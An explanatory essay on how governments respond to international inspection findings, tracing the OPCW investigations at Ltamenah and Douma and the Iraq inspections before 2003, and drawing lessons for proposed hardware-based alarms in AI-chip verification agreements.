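# Political disputes over international inspection findings, and what they imply for AI hardware alarms

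## From a measurement to a political decision

Under arms control treaties and some United Nations Security Council resolutions, inspectors collect evidence on whether states are meeting their obligations and report their conclusions. Governments then decide how to respond. They often disagree, sometimes about the evidence and sometimes for reasons that have little to do with it. Some have rejected well-supported findings, while others have overstated cautious findings or cited them to support actions they had already chosen. An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could face similar disputes if it used monitoring devices in or around AI chips to report possible violations, as some proposals suggest.

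Part of the confusion comes from phrases like "the inspectors found a violation," which can mean that an instrument gave an unusual reading, that experts reached a conclusion about an event, that they named a culprit, or that governments voted to declare a treaty broken. Different people take these steps, often years apart. A 2017 chemical attack in Syria is a useful example because the case went through all four.

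### Ltamenah, 2017 to 2021

At about six in the morning on 30 March 2017, people sheltering in caves outside Ltamenah, a village in northern Syria that the government did not control, heard a jet and then four explosions, the third quieter than the rest. They came out to find people shaking, foaming and falling down, and some of the rescuers also collapsed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning them, already had a Fact-Finding Mission investigating an earlier attack there. The mission learned of this one from contacts in non-governmental organisations and received soil from the site on 12 April.

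A laboratory's measurement of such soil is a *signal*, meaning a raw measurement or automatic alarm that may or may not indicate a violation. The signals from Ltamenah did not all agree. The OPCW (2017) report on the incident lists one soil sample in which two laboratories detected nothing, and another in which one laboratory detected the nerve agent sarin and the other only related compounds. Some hospital records gave the diagnosis as chlorine poisoning, so anyone relying on those records alone would have named the wrong chemical. Interviewees explained that hospitals assumed chlorine whenever many patients arrived with signs of chemical poisoning, and that the first diagnosis stayed on file even if doctors later ruled it out.

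A *finding* is a technical body's stated conclusion about what happened or what is present. In November 2017, the mission published its finding that sarin had "more than likely" been the weapon. It based this on the laboratory results, the patients' symptoms, and metal fragments that looked like parts of a chemical munition. It did not claim certainty because the inspectors had been unable to visit the site soon after the attack, and Syrian rescue workers had collected the samples for them.

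The mission had to stop there because its mandate excluded the question of who was responsible. Answering that question, which is called *attribution*, takes further evidence, because a finding that sarin was used does not identify who used it. The OPCW's attribution team explains in a footnote to its first report (OPCW, 2020) that an attack one side staged with real chemical weapons to blame the other would still count as use. Member states had called for such a team in June 2018, and in April 2020 it concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force Su-22 from Shayrat airbase had dropped a bomb containing sarin.

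*Reasonable grounds* is a *standard of proof*, a rule about how strong the evidence must be before a body states a conclusion. The team required enough reliable information, consistent with other information, to let "an ordinarily prudent person" reasonably believe that someone was involved. Criminal courts require stronger evidence to convict, and the team compared its standard to the one for an arrest warrant at the International Criminal Court. The team thought that only the highest levels of the Syrian armed forces could have ordered such attacks, but it could not establish the chain of command even to this lower standard.

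It also wrote that it had no authority to find Syria in breach of the treaty. Deciding whether a state has kept its legal obligations is a *compliance judgement*, which was up to the member states. Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, likewise left further action to the organisation, the UN Secretary-General and the international community, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the attacks. In October Arias reported that Syria had not done so. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a seat, took up the matter in April 2021. The text it adopted, the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), adds a legal inference to the team's facts: if Syria used chemical weapons in 2017, it had broken the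 treaty's requirement to declare and destroy all of them. In other cases this legal step also requires evidence of intent. UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from a UN research institute and a London research centre, says a compliance process should distinguish minor infringements from substantial ones, and accidents from deliberate breaches.

The vote was 87 in favour and 15 against, with 34 abstentions, according to DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*. The measure needed a two-thirds majority and would have failed if abstentions had counted, since 87 is 64 per cent of 136. All of these states had the same report. The Russian Federation (2021), explaining its vote, called the decision "a black day" in the organisation's history.

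The same decision contained the *response*, meaning what states do once they have judged that a violation occurred. Syria lost its right to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office. The penalty came four years after the attack, and no member had received it since the OPCW began work in 1997 (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021). By the time the Executive Council restored the voting rights in July 2026, the government that lost them had fallen. *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (Naharnet, 2026) describes the move as a reward for the new government's cooperation.

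### Technical bodies and political bodies

The Fact-Finding Mission and the attribution team both belong to the OPCW's secretariat. The secretariat is a *technical body*, an organisation of inspectors and scientists that gathers and analyses evidence under a treaty or resolution. The Council and the Conference are *political bodies*, made up of member states that receive the evidence and decide what to do about it. All of these bodies are called "the OPCW", so a newspaper report that says "the OPCW found" may refer to the secretariat's analysis or to a vote by member states.

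The Conference appoints the Director-General on the Council's recommendation. The secretariat must tell the Council about any doubts over compliance that it cannot resolve with the state concerned. The Conference may then suspend a state's rights, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, or refer the case to the United Nations. Syria Direct explains that the Conference cannot expel a member.

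The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna has the same two parts. Its inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and its Director General reports what they saw and what they could not account for. The 35-state Board of Governors, which appoints the Director General with the approval of the full membership, decides whether to declare a state non-compliant. Dorn and Scott (2000), in *Compliance mechanisms for disarmament treaties*, cite the Agency's Statute, under which the Board acts on "any non-compliance which it finds to have occurred". The Board made such decisions about Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993, and it can report a violation to the Security Council.

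The Security Council also set up its own inspectors for Iraq. It created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to oversee the removal of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. In 1999 it replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The Secretary-General appointed the head of each, with the Council's approval in UNMOVIC's case. Both commissions could report what they had found and what Iraq had failed to explain, and the Council decided whether Iraq was in breach.

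The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has the least power of these bodies to draw conclusions. The treaty has not entered into force, so a Preparatory Commission of the signatory states runs the organisation and appoints its Executive Secretary. A worldwide network of sensors sends data to a centre in Vienna, where analysts estimate the time, location and size of an event. Governments then judge whether it was a nuclear explosion. On-site inspections could help to settle the matter, but they cannot begin until the treaty is in force, and even then 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's Executive Council would have to approve each one.

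Most of these routes end at the UN Security Council, a political body of fifteen states. The General Assembly elects ten of them for two-year terms. The other five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent members, and any of them can veto a decision. The Council can order sanctions or authorise force. When the OPCW suspended Syria's rights in 2021, Syria Direct wrote that further sanctions from the Council were unlikely because Russia and China could block them.

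Not every government accepts that an international organisation may judge compliance. Dorn and Scott write that during negotiations on the chemical weapons treaty, the United States did not want the OPCW to vote on "whether a Party is complying". The final text says that the Conference "shall review" compliance, and the United States continued to maintain that the final decision belonged to each state. Dorn and Scott predicted that the OPCW's political organs would make such decisions anyway and that others would treat them as authoritative. Two decades later, the United States co-sponsored the vote on Syria.

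During the Cold War, the two superpowers mostly avoided this quarrel by verifying each other, chiefly with satellites. In *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, Chayes (2006), a former Under Secretary of the US Air Force, thinks that the move to outside organisations added a source of distrust, because parties now also worry whether the inspectors are objective and competent. But the older arrangement could also fail, because a commission of two hostile states can deadlock, as UNIDIR and VERTIC note. The accuser is then left with unilateral measures, which may include leaving the treaty.

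### Iklé's question

Around 1960, the debate on arms control was largely about how to catch violators. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this was only half of the problem. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection doesn't deter anyone who expects to come out ahead after being caught. His article *After Detection—What?*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, made the argument famous.

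Some simple algebra (the notation is not Iklé's) shows how much depends on the second half. Suppose a violation is worth *G* to the state that commits it, inspectors detect it with probability *p*, and other states respond to a detected violation with probability *r*. If a response merely cancels the gain, the violator can expect (1 − *pr*)*G*, which is above zero unless detection and response are both certain. Deterrence therefore needs an added penalty *C*, large enough that *prC* exceeds (1 − *pr*)*G*. With a 90 per cent chance of detection and a certain response, *C* must be just over a ninth of *G*. If the chance of a response drops to one in five, *C* must be more than four and a half times *G*, and even with perfect detection it would have to be more than four times *G*.

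Iklé was pessimistic about most of the possible responses to a violation. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) sets out the reasoning in his article. World opinion has a short memory, and the injured country may not want to put its other policies at risk over something already done. Military measures that only restore the balance that would have existed without the treaty leave the cheater no worse off than before. Iklé put this from the cheater's side as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He had more hope for measures that go beyond restoration, such as a lasting military build-up. But these cost the injured country money and risk an arms race, so a violator may doubt that the country will take them.

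Later cases support his main point that proof of a violation does not determine the response. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) compared four in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*. By 1927, Britain and France had tired of enforcing Germany's disarmament. The United States insisted for more than six years that the Soviet Union dismantle an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, and eventually prevailed. It moved from threats to inducements with North Korea, and it invaded Iraq. Koch and colleagues think the difference in stakes and resolve between violator and enforcer may have mattered most. They concede that their sample is skewed because every case involves a violation, so it cannot show how often the fear of detection prevents one. They also say the violations in these cases are not in dispute, which is hard to square with their description of Iraq's as "real and apparent".

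Roberts adds that in a treaty with many members, one state's cheating may threaten only a few of the others. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. Iklé had less reason to consider this difficulty because he was writing in a world of two blocs.

### Pretext and dismissal

A *pretext* is a finding that a government cites to justify an action it chose on other grounds and would have taken even with weaker evidence or none. *Dismissal*, the opposite failure, is a refusal to accept or act on a finding for reasons other than the quality of its evidence, so stronger evidence would not change the government's position.

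Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s is close to a pure case of dismissal. Dorn and Scott recall that the UN Secretary-General verified it while the major powers were arming Iraq. More often, the motive is harder to see. Roberts suspects that some US allies found it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to agree to punitive measures, but he also thinks Washington gave them real cause for doubt by making accusations it could not support. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) blames Washington itself, which it says is reluctant to act on known violations because it wants to keep the arms control process alive. If it is right about the motive, that would also be dismissal. Identifying a pretext is no easier, because it requires evidence of when and why a government made its choice, which inspectors do not collect.

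No AI treaty with hardware verification is in force, so predictions of how governments would treat an *AI hardware alarm* have to rest on proposals and on cases like these. Such an alarm is a report, from monitoring built into or around AI chips, that the chips' use may have broken an agreement. It would be a signal, with the same standing as the soil from Ltamenah before anyone had interviewed a witness. UNIDIR and VERTIC warned in 2003 that monitoring technology produces false alarms about non-compliance unless systems are in place to screen and analyse the data carefully. Governments have not yet agreed on who would do that work for AI chips, or on who would then judge compliance.

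## Weapons unaccounted for and weapons present: Iraq before 2003

The inspectors who investigated Ltamenah had soil to test, whereas much of the evidence in Iraq came from bookkeeping. Iraq had made chemical and biological weapons in the 1980s, and after 1991 inspectors tried to establish what had become of them. Where the records were incomplete, they called the material *unaccounted for*, meaning that Iraq had once made or imported it but no one had documented its use or destruction. The American and British governments went further and asserted that Iraq still had such weapons. They invaded in March 2003, and no one has since found the stockpiles they described.

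### How inspectors calculated the gaps

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council's Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up these weapons, along with ballistic missiles that could fly more than 150 kilometres, and to let inspectors supervise the destruction. Iraq handed over a good deal. Its officials later told UNSCOM that they had also destroyed a good deal in secret that summer, and that most of the paperwork had gone too. UNSCOM, and UNMOVIC after it, therefore had to work out a balance for each kind of weapon and each ingredient:

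unaccounted for = (made + imported) − (used + destroyed with proof + declared and still held)

Inspectors calculated the weapons unaccounted for by subtracting those used or destroyed from those produced, and every term was uncertain. They estimated production from factory reports, suppliers' records and the capacity of the equipment, and use from military records of the 1980–1988 war with Iran. To check Iraq's account of secret destruction, they dug up fragments and took samples. Because the quantities were large, a small error in any of them could produce an alarming gap. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a 173-page working document, groups about 100 open questions into 29 clusters.

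One gap arose because two Iraqi accounts differed. Iraq had declared that it used about 19,500 chemical bombs in the war with Iran. In 1998 an UNSCOM inspector found a document in a safe at air force headquarters that put the number at about 13,000, but Iraqi minders took it from her. When Iraq eventually gave the document to UNMOVIC, UNMOVIC treated the difference of 6,526 bombs as unaccounted for. Hans Blix, who headed UNMOVIC, told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that those bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent (Blix 2003, *An Update on Inspection*). Iraq replied that the officer who compiled the document had lacked the records of three airbases, which it had lost in 1991. If the lost records explained the whole difference, the bombs had been dropped on Iran in the 1980s and none were missing. UNMOVIC was still reviewing this explanation in March 2003.

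Iraq also could not account for some 550 of the about 70,000 artillery shells it had filled, mostly with mustard agent. UNMOVIC took this seriously because mustard agent degrades slowly, and samples from other shells were still very pure after twelve years. In March 2003, an Iraqi commission suggested that the shortfall existed only because Iraq's declaration had used approximate figures.

The estimate of missing anthrax depended on a longer chain of inference. Iraq declared that it had made about 8,500 litres and destroyed the remainder in 1991. UNMOVIC suspected that Iraq had made more. Inspectors had found traces of anthrax on equipment at a vaccine plant where Iraq said it had made none, and a senior scientist said the fermenters there had been running in January 1991. Together with those at the main plant, they could have produced about 7,000 litres in the two weeks before the Gulf War.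 That would have used about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and Iraq said 167 kilograms had been lost or stolen. Information that UNMOVIC did not disclose pointed to a similar extra quantity. UNMOVIC then reasoned that Iraq had moved about 10,000 litres away from the plant before the bombing and was unlikely to have brought it back to destroy in July, when inspectors might arrive at any time. It wrote of a "strong presumption" that this anthrax had escaped destruction and might still exist.

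Blix was more cautious than UNMOVIC's document. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, conducted in June 2003, he said that anthrax was the only case in which UNMOVIC had come close to asserting that something remained. He had reviewed the evidence with his scientists and decided that it was not compelling, so he did not make the claim.

Any weapons that Iraq had not accounted for were not necessarily still usable. UNMOVIC thought that any botulinum toxin left over from 1991 would have lost its potency, and that rockets filled with nerve agent had probably deteriorated too far to use.

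### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq then kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last opportunity to disarm and demanded immediate, unconditional and active cooperation. Inspections resumed on 27 November. By the time they stopped in mid-March 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and the IAEA, which dealt with nuclear questions, 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

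The inspectors gave no notice of their visits, and Iraq almost always let them in promptly. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) records no convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew in advance where the inspectors were going. By the end of February, UNMOVIC had screened three-quarters of more than 300 chemical and biological samples, and the results agreed with Iraq's declarations. But the inspectors asked for 54 private interviews and got 14.

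On 27 January, Blix told the Council that Iraq was cooperating on process but not on substance, meaning that it gave inspectors access but did not explain the gaps in its account of its weapons. Iraq had submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, most of it reprinted from earlier documents. A table listing imports of about 650 kilograms of bacterial growth medium was missing, and someone had renumbered the pages, which led Blix to think that the omission was deliberate. His inspectors had also found several empty warheads for chemical rockets in a fairly new bunker. He said that Iraq might have overlooked them, as it claimed, or that there might be many more.

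Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, reported the same day that his inspectors had made 139 visits to some 106 locations and identified no prohibited nuclear activities. This account comes from *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, a section of the report of Sir John Chilcot's British inquiry into the war.

Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented the American case to the Council on 5 February. He played recordings of intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described lorries that Iraq had supposedly fitted out as biological weapons factories. He called his material "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". He cited UNMOVIC's figures of 6,500 bombs and 1,000 tonnes of agent, and gave a "conservative estimate" that Iraq had a stockpile of between 100 and 500 tons. Blix had reported a discrepancy between two sets of records, but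 Powell claimed that Iraq possessed the weapons.

Nine days later, Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, said that UNMOVIC had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a few empty munitions. He did not rule out that the 1,000 tonnes existed, but warned, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". In one of Powell's examples, American analysts had concluded from satellite pictures that Iraq had cleared a munitions depot before an inspection. Blix pointed out that the two pictures were taken several weeks apart, and that the movement could just as easily have been routine.

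UNMOVIC did find one prohibited weapon in quantity, the Al Samoud 2 missile. Iraq had declared the missile, which had flown as far as 183 kilometres in tests, but argued that it fell within the permitted range of 150 kilometres. On 10 and 11 February, UNMOVIC convened experts from China, France, Germany, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States, who agreed unanimously that the missile could exceed that limit. UNMOVIC ordered its destruction on 21 February, and Iraq began to comply on 1 March. By 17 March, Iraq had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads, according to a press statement on the website of the IAEA (2003).

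In the missile case, unlike the chemical and biological gaps, inspectors had an object and a numerical limit, independent experts had test data, and Iraq gave way within weeks. Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, told the Council on 7 March that this was a substantial measure of disarmament: "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks." He described Iraq's recent efforts as active, even "proactive", but said that after three or four months they could not count as immediate. He thought strong outside pressure probably explained the good access. He estimated that he needed months more, not weeks or years.

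ElBaradei went further that day, saying that after three months the IAEA had found "no evidence or plausible indications" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. PBS NewsHour's *Blix, ElBaradei Deliver Mixed Report on Iraqi Disarmament* (2003) recounts how the foreign ministers then drew opposite conclusions from the same briefings. Dominique de Villepin of France saw proof that inspections were working, while Powell saw a "catalogue of non-cooperation". In *The Cost of Ignoring UN Inspectors* (2013), Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, writes that the next day President George W. Bush said in a radio address that the inspectors needed no more time because Saddam Hussein was still refusing to disarm. Thielmann adds that Washington never put to a vote its request for authority to use force, which three permanent members of the Council opposed.

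### The aluminium tubes

Two of the nuclear allegations were easier to check than the chemical and biological ones, because each rested on something an expert could examine. The first began around 2001, when an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) noticed that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. He suspected that they were for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that bombs need. Robert Kelley, who was the deputy for analysis in the IAEA's Iraq team, writes in *Twenty years ago in Iraq* that other American experts soon rejected the idea. The story reached the press anyway in September 2002, and both Bush and Powell later repeated it.

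Iraq said the tubes were bodies for small rockets copied from an Italian model, the Medusa. Rocket bodies and centrifuges both need strong metal, so the tubes' strength could not settle the question. The American case therefore relied heavily on the tolerances Iraq had specified, which were tighter than a simple rocket seemed to require. The CIA had consulted the US National Ground Intelligence Center, which said ground-to-ground rockets did not need such tubes. Kelley thinks the centre did not know about the Medusa, an air-launched rocket that Iraq was adapting to fire from the ground, and that the Air Force's research laboratory would have recognised the match.

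The IAEA tested the rocket explanation in Iraq by examining the programme's purchasing records, manufacturing, tests and military stocks. Its inspectors also knew that UNSCOM and the IAEA had found thousands of identical tubes in the 1990s. On 27 January, ElBaradei gave the provisional view that the tubes were consistent with rockets and that Iraq could not have used them for centrifuges without modification. He added that trying to buy them for either purpose violated Resolution 687.

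By 7 March, his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. He also explained how the tolerances had come about. Iraqi engineers had measured a few imported rockets in the 1980s and struggled to make working copies, and a series of committees had changed the specifications as the project dragged on. Powell replied at the same meeting that Iraq had been looking in a European country for tubes 50 per cent more exact than those in rocket motor casings. But that precision did not count against the rocket explanation, because the committees' papers showed that rocket engineers had a reason to ask for it. After the war, Kelley writes, the American search team reached the same conclusion as the IAEA.

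### The Niger documents

The second allegation was that Iraq had tried to buy yellowcake, a semi-processed uranium ore, from Niger. On 27 January, ElBaradei told the Council that the IAEA did not have enough information about reported uranium purchases and would appreciate more. The next evening, Bush said in his State of the Union address that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

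Some documents did exist, but Kelley writes that the IAEA could not get them for several months, until someone in the State Department passed them on unofficially. The head of the IAEA's Iraq team then showed within hours that they were crude forgeries. The inspectors compared the format and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government. One letter, dated 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The inspectors also interviewed Iraqi officials, who described a diplomat's tour of several African countries in 1999. On 7 March, ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were "not authentic" and that the allegations based on them were "unfounded".

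Iraq could still have sought uranium even though the documents were forged. The British government maintained that it had other sources, and a British review under Lord Butler accepted in 2004 that these gave it a sound basis for saying that Iraq had sought uranium, though they did not establish a purchase. Even a proven attempt would have been weak evidence of a weapons programme, because Iraq already had uranium it could have diverted, as Kelley points out, and the IAEA had found no enrichment plant.

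### The argument from missing records

For chemical and biological weapons, much of the public case relied on a short argument:

1. Iraq once had these weapons.
2. It has not proved that it destroyed them all.
3. Therefore it still has them.

No one seriously disputed the first statement. Iraq had used chemical weapons extensively against Iran, and UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of large quantities of them. The second was also true. Blix said in his final briefing, in June 2003, that neither inspections nor Iraqi explanations had shortened the list of missing items (United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003)). But the conclusion follows only if a government that had destroyed its weapons would be able and willing to prove it.

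There were good reasons to expect Iraq to have proof of what it had destroyed and to share it. Hans Blix, the head of the UN inspection commission, thought a state with such a developed bureaucracy ought to have budgets, shipping papers and production reports. In early 2003 Iraq gave him lists of people who had taken part in the secret destruction of weapons in 1991, including 83 in the chemical field. He found it mystifying that Iraq could know who had transported what but have no record of how much. Iraq also had a strong motive to produce any proof it had, because it was under sanctions and an invasion was approaching.

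The lack of proof that Iraq had destroyed its anthrax was poor evidence of whether it had hidden the anthrax, because proof would also be missing if Iraq had poured it away in secret and burned the papers. Iraq said that it had destroyed the biological weapons documents along with the weapons. It offered to measure the anthrax it said it had poured into the ground twelve years earlier, but UNMOVIC's experts doubted that the quantity was still measurable. Witnesses might have been afraid to speak freely. Saddam Hussein may also have wanted his neighbours to remain unsure, which Blix compared to putting up a "Beware of the dog" sign without owning a dog, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2004).

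Supporters of the argument could reply that Iraq had lied before. It denied having a biological weapons programme until 1995 and disguised the main plant as a civilian one, which was a fair reason to distrust its word. Blix, a lawyer, objected that a court does not treat guilt on one charge as proof of another. He also noticed, as few others had, that UNSCOM had hardly ever discovered hidden weapons. It had mostly destroyed weapons that Iraq declared, nearly all of them before the end of 1994. After Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the arms industry, defected in 1995, Iraq handed over papers from his farm. They exposed lies about past programmes but did not lead anyone to a hidden weapon. Iraq's record of deceit was therefore stronger evidence that it would conceal its past than that it was keeping a stockpile.

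Resolution 1441 gave the two governments a better argument. The Council had placed the burden of proof on Iraq, and had reason to, because Iraq had invaded a neighbour and misled inspectors for years. UNMOVIC accepted this, writing that "the onus is clearly on Iraq" to provide the information. On this view nobody had to show that weapons existed, because failing to cooperate was itself a breach. Blix's statement that cooperation had not been immediate supports this argument. The British Foreign Secretary, Jack Straw, relied on it on 7 March when he said that Iraq was not complying "fully, unconditionally and actively".

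A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence does not settle a question. It can justify judging Iraq non-compliant and keeping sanctions in place, but it does not make it any more likely that a particular bunker contains anthrax. Blix kept to this distinction, saying that if Iraq could not produce evidence, no one could be confident that the weapons had gone, and there was no ground for lifting sanctions. Bush, Powell and the British Prime Minister, Tony Blair, told the public that Iraq had the weapons, a factual claim that needed evidence the resolution could not supply. Establishing a breach also did not settle what the response should be. The US and British governments held that existing resolutions already authorised force, while most of the Council wanted inspections to continue.

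### What an empty search is worth

The inspectors had searched hundreds of sites without finding a stockpile. How much this should have changed someone's mind depends on how likely they thought Iraq was to have weapons beforehand, and on how likely the search was to find the weapons if they existed.

Imagine 100 countries with Iraq's history, and suppose that 90 of them have hidden weapons. Inspectors search all 100. If a search finds existing weapons half the time, it misses them in 45 countries and also comes up empty in the 10 that have none. Of the 55 countries with empty searches, 45 have weapons, or 82 per cent. If a search finds existing weapons nine times in ten, it misses them in only 9 countries, and the share falls to 9 out of 19, or 47 per cent. In general, with a prior belief *P* and a chance *d* of finding weapons that exist, the belief that remains after an empty search is

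*P*(1 − *d*) / [*P*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *P*)]

Someone who was 90 per cent sure at the start that Iraq had weapons could therefore reasonably still think, after the same inspections, that it probably did. Lowering that person's estimate to 10 per cent would take a search that was almost 99 per cent certain to find any weapons that existed. But even the weaker search should have lowered the estimate somewhat, and a government that was exactly as sure in March as it had been in November was treating the inspections as worthless.

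The chance of detection, *d*, varied by weapon. Enriching uranium takes large plants and specialised equipment, and the IAEA had destroyed Iraq's. According to its 2003 work programme, the agency considered no nuclear disarmament issue unresolved when inspectors left in 1998. If its search was 99 per cent likely to detect a revived programme, finding nothing would lower a 90 per cent belief that one existed to 8 per cent. A few thousand litres of anthrax would be much easier to hide. If inspectors had a 20 per cent chance of finding it, finding nothing would lower a 90 per cent belief that it existed only to 88 per cent. These values are illustrative, but they help to explain why ElBaradei could come close to a negative conclusion while Blix could not.

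Adding up inspections does not solve the problem, because they can all fail for the same reason. One well-hidden depot that appeared on no one's list would have escaped all 731. If searches failed for unrelated reasons and each had an even chance of success, two failed searches would lower a 90 per cent probability that weapons were present to 69 per cent, and 731 would lower it almost to zero. UNMOVIC also admitted that lorries and underground rooms were difficult to check. Inspectors can also visit a weapons plant without recognising it. Ewen Buchanan, UNMOVIC's spokesman, told The Herald that weapons specialists had gone to one Iraqi facility that officials described as a protein factory, and that experts in protein production would have seen within five minutes that its layout did not fit that purpose.

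Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, made a similar objection to the IAEA on 9 March, saying it had missed Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991, 1995 and 1998. Blix, who had run the Agency until 1997, accepted the first charge. Before the Gulf War, its inspectors mainly checked places that governments had declared. But he said the programme revealed in 1995 was a crash effort from 1990 and 1991 that had already failed, and that he had no idea what she meant by 1998. The failure before 1991 was a reason to doubt inspections limited to declared sites, but a weaker reason to doubt the far more intrusive searches of 2003.

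The searches also tested the sources behind the 90 per cent. Blix said that UNMOVIC had visited many sites on the advice of intelligence agencies and found something in only three cases: a cache of nuclear documents, some boosters and several empty chemical warheads. If an informant's directions repeatedly lead nowhere, the informant's other reports should be trusted less too. The calculation above ignores this effect by holding the prior fixed, so it probably understates how much the empty searches should have mattered to governments that relied on those informants.

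### What investigators found after the invasion

The occupying powers created the Iraq Survey Group, under CIA direction, to find the weapons. It could go anywhere and question captured officials. Its first head, David Kay, told the US Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong". The group's final report that autumn concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had not resumed chemical weapons production or the nuclear programme since. It also judged that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to restart them once sanctions ended. Iraq's basic claim about 1991 had been true, although Iraq could not prove it.

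Some of the missing munitions did turn up. C. J. Chivers reported in the *New York Times* in 2014 that American and Iraqi troops had found about 5,000 old chemical shells, rockets and bombs, all from before 1991 and many in poor condition. Some were still dangerous and injured soldiers. They were left over from the programme that inspectors had been trying to account for, and did not support the claim that Iraq had restarted production.

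Kelley says the UN inspectors had it "almost perfectly right". This is fair to the IAEA but too generous to UNMOVIC, which never concluded that Iraq had no weapons and whose presumption about anthrax was wrong. Blix thought in December 2002 that Iraq probably had weapons, but he did not report that belief as a finding, and his warnings about the word "unaccounted" proved correct.

American investigators also made mistakes. In May 2003 the CIA examined trailers found in Iraq and wrote that their "only consistent, logical purpose" was making biological agent, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Search For WMD In Iraq Fuels Crisis Of Credibility Over Pre-War Claims* (2003). Within days President Bush announced that the United States had found mobile biological weapons facilities. The Iraqis said the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons, and the Iraq Survey Group later agreed.

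Blix accused the two governments of replacing the question marks in the inspectors' reports with exclamation marks. The official inquiries described similar handling of intelligence. In July 2004 the US Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the main judgements in the secret American estimate of October 2002 overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. The public version also left out phrases such as "we judge", which had marked statements as opinions, and did not identify the agencies that disagreed. The committee thought these omissions misrepresented the analysts' views to the public. It found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, although some Democratic members thought it had defined pressure too narrowly.

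The Butler review, which reported the same month, found that qualifications had been dropped in Britain too. In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for ministers, had called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy". When Blair presented the government's public dossier to Parliament that September, he called the picture "extensive, detailed and authoritative". More reports had arrived by then, but Butler concluded that the dossier had gone to the outer limits of what the intelligence allowed and had not made the intelligence's weaknesses clear. He also criticised the dossier for claiming that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes without explaining that this probably meant battlefield munitions.

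In 2016 the Chilcot inquiry concluded that the British government had presented the threat from Iraq with a certainty that the evidence did not justify. Blair had written in the dossier's foreword that the intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The inquiry found that the intelligence had not established this, and that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told him so.

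## What happened at Douma and who was responsible

The governments that invaded Iraq claimed more than the inspectors had found, whereas Syria and Russia rejected two findings about a chemical attack on Douma, a city about ten kilometres north-east of Damascus. The first, that someone had used chlorine there, took inspectors eleven months. The second, that the Syrian air force had dropped it, took almost five years.

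Syrian government forces had besieged the area around Douma since April 2013. By late March 2018 the city was the last part still in rebel hands, held by the Islamist group Jaysh al-Islam. Talks on the group's surrender broke down on 6 April and heavy bombing resumed. On the evening of 7 April, people with breathing difficulties began arriving at a hospital, and rescuers found dozens of dead in an apartment block with a yellow gas cylinder on its roof. A second cylinder lay on a bed in an empty building nearby. Jaysh al-Islam negotiated its surrender the next morning. On 14 April, a week before inspectors reached either building, the United States, Britain and France bombed two Syrian military sites in response.

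### Two teams and two questions

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission took samples at the apartment block on 21 April and at the empty building on 25 April. Its final report, OPCW (2019), stated that objects at both places had been in contact with "reactive chlorine" and that the laboratories had detected no nerve agents. It concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical was likely chlorine gas. The term "reactive chlorine" left room for doubt because it also covers the active ingredient of household bleach.

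As at Ltamenah, the mission had no mandate to determine who was responsible. Member states had by then created a power to assign blame, but the team investigating Douma did not have it, according to DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019).

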